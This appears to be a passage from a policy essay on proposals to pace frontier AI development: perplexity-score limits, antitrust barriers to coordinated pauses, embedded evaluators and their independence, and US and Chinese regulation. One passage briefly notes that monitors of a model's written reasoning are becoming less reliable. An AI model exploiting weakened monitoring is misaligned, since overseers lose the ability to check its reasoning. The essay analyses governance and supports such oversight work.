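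OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which outsiders can't see. An independent body could test every company's models on a secret collection of new writing, but a model trained mostly on code would still do badly on novels. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a good perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

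Pachocki admits that nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which perplexity score, and says OpenAI may not even be testing for the next ones. Perplexity is therefore a poor way to predict a particular danger, but companies could still use it to decide when to pause and check for new abilities. He also expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as scores approach the lowest possible value, which is unknown, so the agreed steps between pauses would have to get smaller.

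The condition for moving past the limit is vaguer than the limit. Pachocki's example is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI finds less and less reliable. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A company at the limit could therefore claim to have met the condition whenever it wanted to continue.

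### What competition law allows

Competing companies generally may not agree to hold back their products. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court can rule a plain agreement to limit output illegal without considering its benefits. In less obvious cases, judges weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

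A good motive does not make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it stopped members from competing on price because cheap engineering could be dangerous. The court rejected this defence and said that arguments that competition itself is harmful should be made to Congress. Developers that jointly delayed a working robot because job centres were overwhelmed would have much the same defence, and would probably lose.

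Antitrust regulators have reason to be suspicious of joint delays. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial. European Union law expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development", and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI companies to stop at a certain perplexity would also limit technical development, although for a better reason. But the EU allows some agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

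The reason for a delay matters legally. Companies have a reasonable case for a shared safety standard, because buyers benefit from knowing that a product has passed a common test. An agreement to protect packers' jobs is harder to defend, because it denies buyers a cheaper product in order to benefit other people.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer pause when its model fails a danger test and notify its rivals, who would then pause related work until safeguards were in place. The paper considers four ways to arrange this: public pressure on each company, a contract between companies, a shared auditor, and a law. It concludes that the scheme is promising but that its designers would have to find a way to avoid breaking antitrust law. The contract looks riskiest because it is an explicit agreement between rivals. The law looks safest because each company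 would only be obeying it, and public pressure is fairly safe if each company decides for itself.

Even talking about restraint in public carries some legal risk. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. A chief executive who says that everyone should build AI more carefully faces much less risk, but would be wise to avoid proposing a specific date or number.

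Amodei accepted in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman seemed less worried, saying in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that companies don't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before they begin giving the public confidence in their safety. He is right about independent auditors and the written safety cases that OpenAI now prepares before some large training runs, because neither requires rivals to limit what they make. His argument doesn't apply to a common limit on capability.

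His remark also implies that the companies had no exemption at the time. The accord signed later that month couldn't give them one, since only Congress can change the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan, but customers can still sue for three times their losses. But companies may lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. That makes a waiting period set by law easier to defend than a private agreement of the same length.

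### What evaluators inside a company can check

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. With access to internal messages and computing records, they could also check training dates and waiting periods, which they couldn't do by testing a finished model.

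Both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this in September, and Anthropic has since let in evaluators, including METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. But thezvi writes that the commitment has not been entirely kept. Companies have given evaluators some access, but less than an employee has, because protecting trade secrets around outsiders is expensive and awkward.

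In early results reported by TechCrunch and relayed by Diario TI, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress in capabilities had nearly doubled over the past year, mainly because the company was using its own AI. A pacing agreement would need this kind of information, but Anthropic kept much of the supporting evidence out of the published findings for commercial reasons, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic could instead give the full evidence to a government agency bound to keep it secret.

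Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can punish banks that refuse. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning $80,000 at the next desk would soon be tempted to apply for one. If the industry's investors paid evaluators as much as its employees, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

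These are strong objections to a voluntary scheme, and bank supervision suggests an answer. Large American banks pay fees to a federal agency, which then employs the examiners and decides where to send them. A similar agency for AI could pay its examiners well, rotate them between companies and bar them from joining a company they had recently inspected. It would also need the power to demand records, because otherwise a company could still decide what to show.

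Independent evaluators also need something definite to check. thezvi worries that a company could easily write a risk report that met the letter of the law. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework to comply with California's law and another for its own use. A limit such as "no capability research for 60 days" is easier to verify than a promise to manage risk responsibly, if the law defines capability research.

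Evaluators would know how many customers a company planned to supply and when, and they could share this with labour ministries and cities. None of the proposals includes this step. A ministry or city needs the information before it can test whether an institution could cope with the demand. Evaluators could not judge for themselves how a court in another state would handle its cases.

### Who should set the pace

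Karpf objects more broadly to AI companies deciding how fast AI develops. He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that the September proposals all suited Anthropic, which already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of others. He also says Anthropic could revise its proposals as soon as they hindered it. He thinks the government should set the rules and hold the industry liable for the harm it causes.

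Amodei's November outline answers part of this complaint. It would let agencies stop a company's work, and companies would remain liable for harm if they hadn't taken reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new law. States could set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas. However, Diario TI mentions a draft bill from Anthropic, reported in October, that would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes. Legislators would learn more from the bills Anthropic supports than from Amodei's essays.

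OpenAI's plan leaves more to the companies. Altman says "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Yet Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds that the proposal gives governments no specific role and includes no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement. One real difficulty, which OpenAI identifies, is that a company that slows down can't tell whether its rivals have too. OpenAI has begun publishing its own scores despite the commercial cost, and other companies could do the same without an agreement.

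A joint slowdown might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, which helps until one of them approaches the frontier. The limits themselves could help or hurt the leader, depending on how they are written. If every company has to stop at the same score, those behind can catch up with the leader. A waiting period that applied only to models better than any rival's would delay only the leader. If it applied whenever a company greatly improved on its own last model, it would also delay companies trying to catch up. Legislators who worry about entrenching incumbents should check which of these rules a bill contains.

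Other critics think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. A ban avoids arguments about when to resume, but someone would still have to define what it covers. The critics can also point to the companies' behaviour since September. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. This was technically consistent with what they had said, since Altman and Amodei both distinguish pacing from stopping, but it shows that pacing can change little for customers or for the people whose jobs those models affect.

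The US government has so far preferred short reviews and voluntary promises. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the June executive order on federal reviews of frontier models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for a review, but Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks. The order he signed allows 30 days. Amodei's proposal also has an upper limit of 90 days and could meet similar objections, though the resistance might be weaker because a company could sell its new model while it waited.

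The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The agreement could help with verification, but it sets no limits. The United States is also tightening controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, which Amodei supports. These controls may lengthen the American lead and give American companies more room to slow down, but they also give China reason to suspect that a joint limit is another way to keep it behind. A joint limit would probably have to apply equally to both countries and let each check the other.

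China's government already controls deployment more directly than the American government does. Since 2023 it has required generative AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment before public release. Its 2024 freeze on robotaxi approvals needed no agreement between companies. Officials outside the industry made that decision about society's readiness, but they apparently didn't use the pause to help taxi drivers.

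Legislators could combine that power with the flu researchers' rule for ending their pause. A developer planning a large deployment would have to tell the affected institutions how many units or users to expect. A labour ministry or an emergency service that failed a stress test at that scale could then ask the regulator to limit deployment in its region. To get a limit, the institution would have to publish what it intended to build and by when. The limit would expire on that date unless the legislature voted to renew it.
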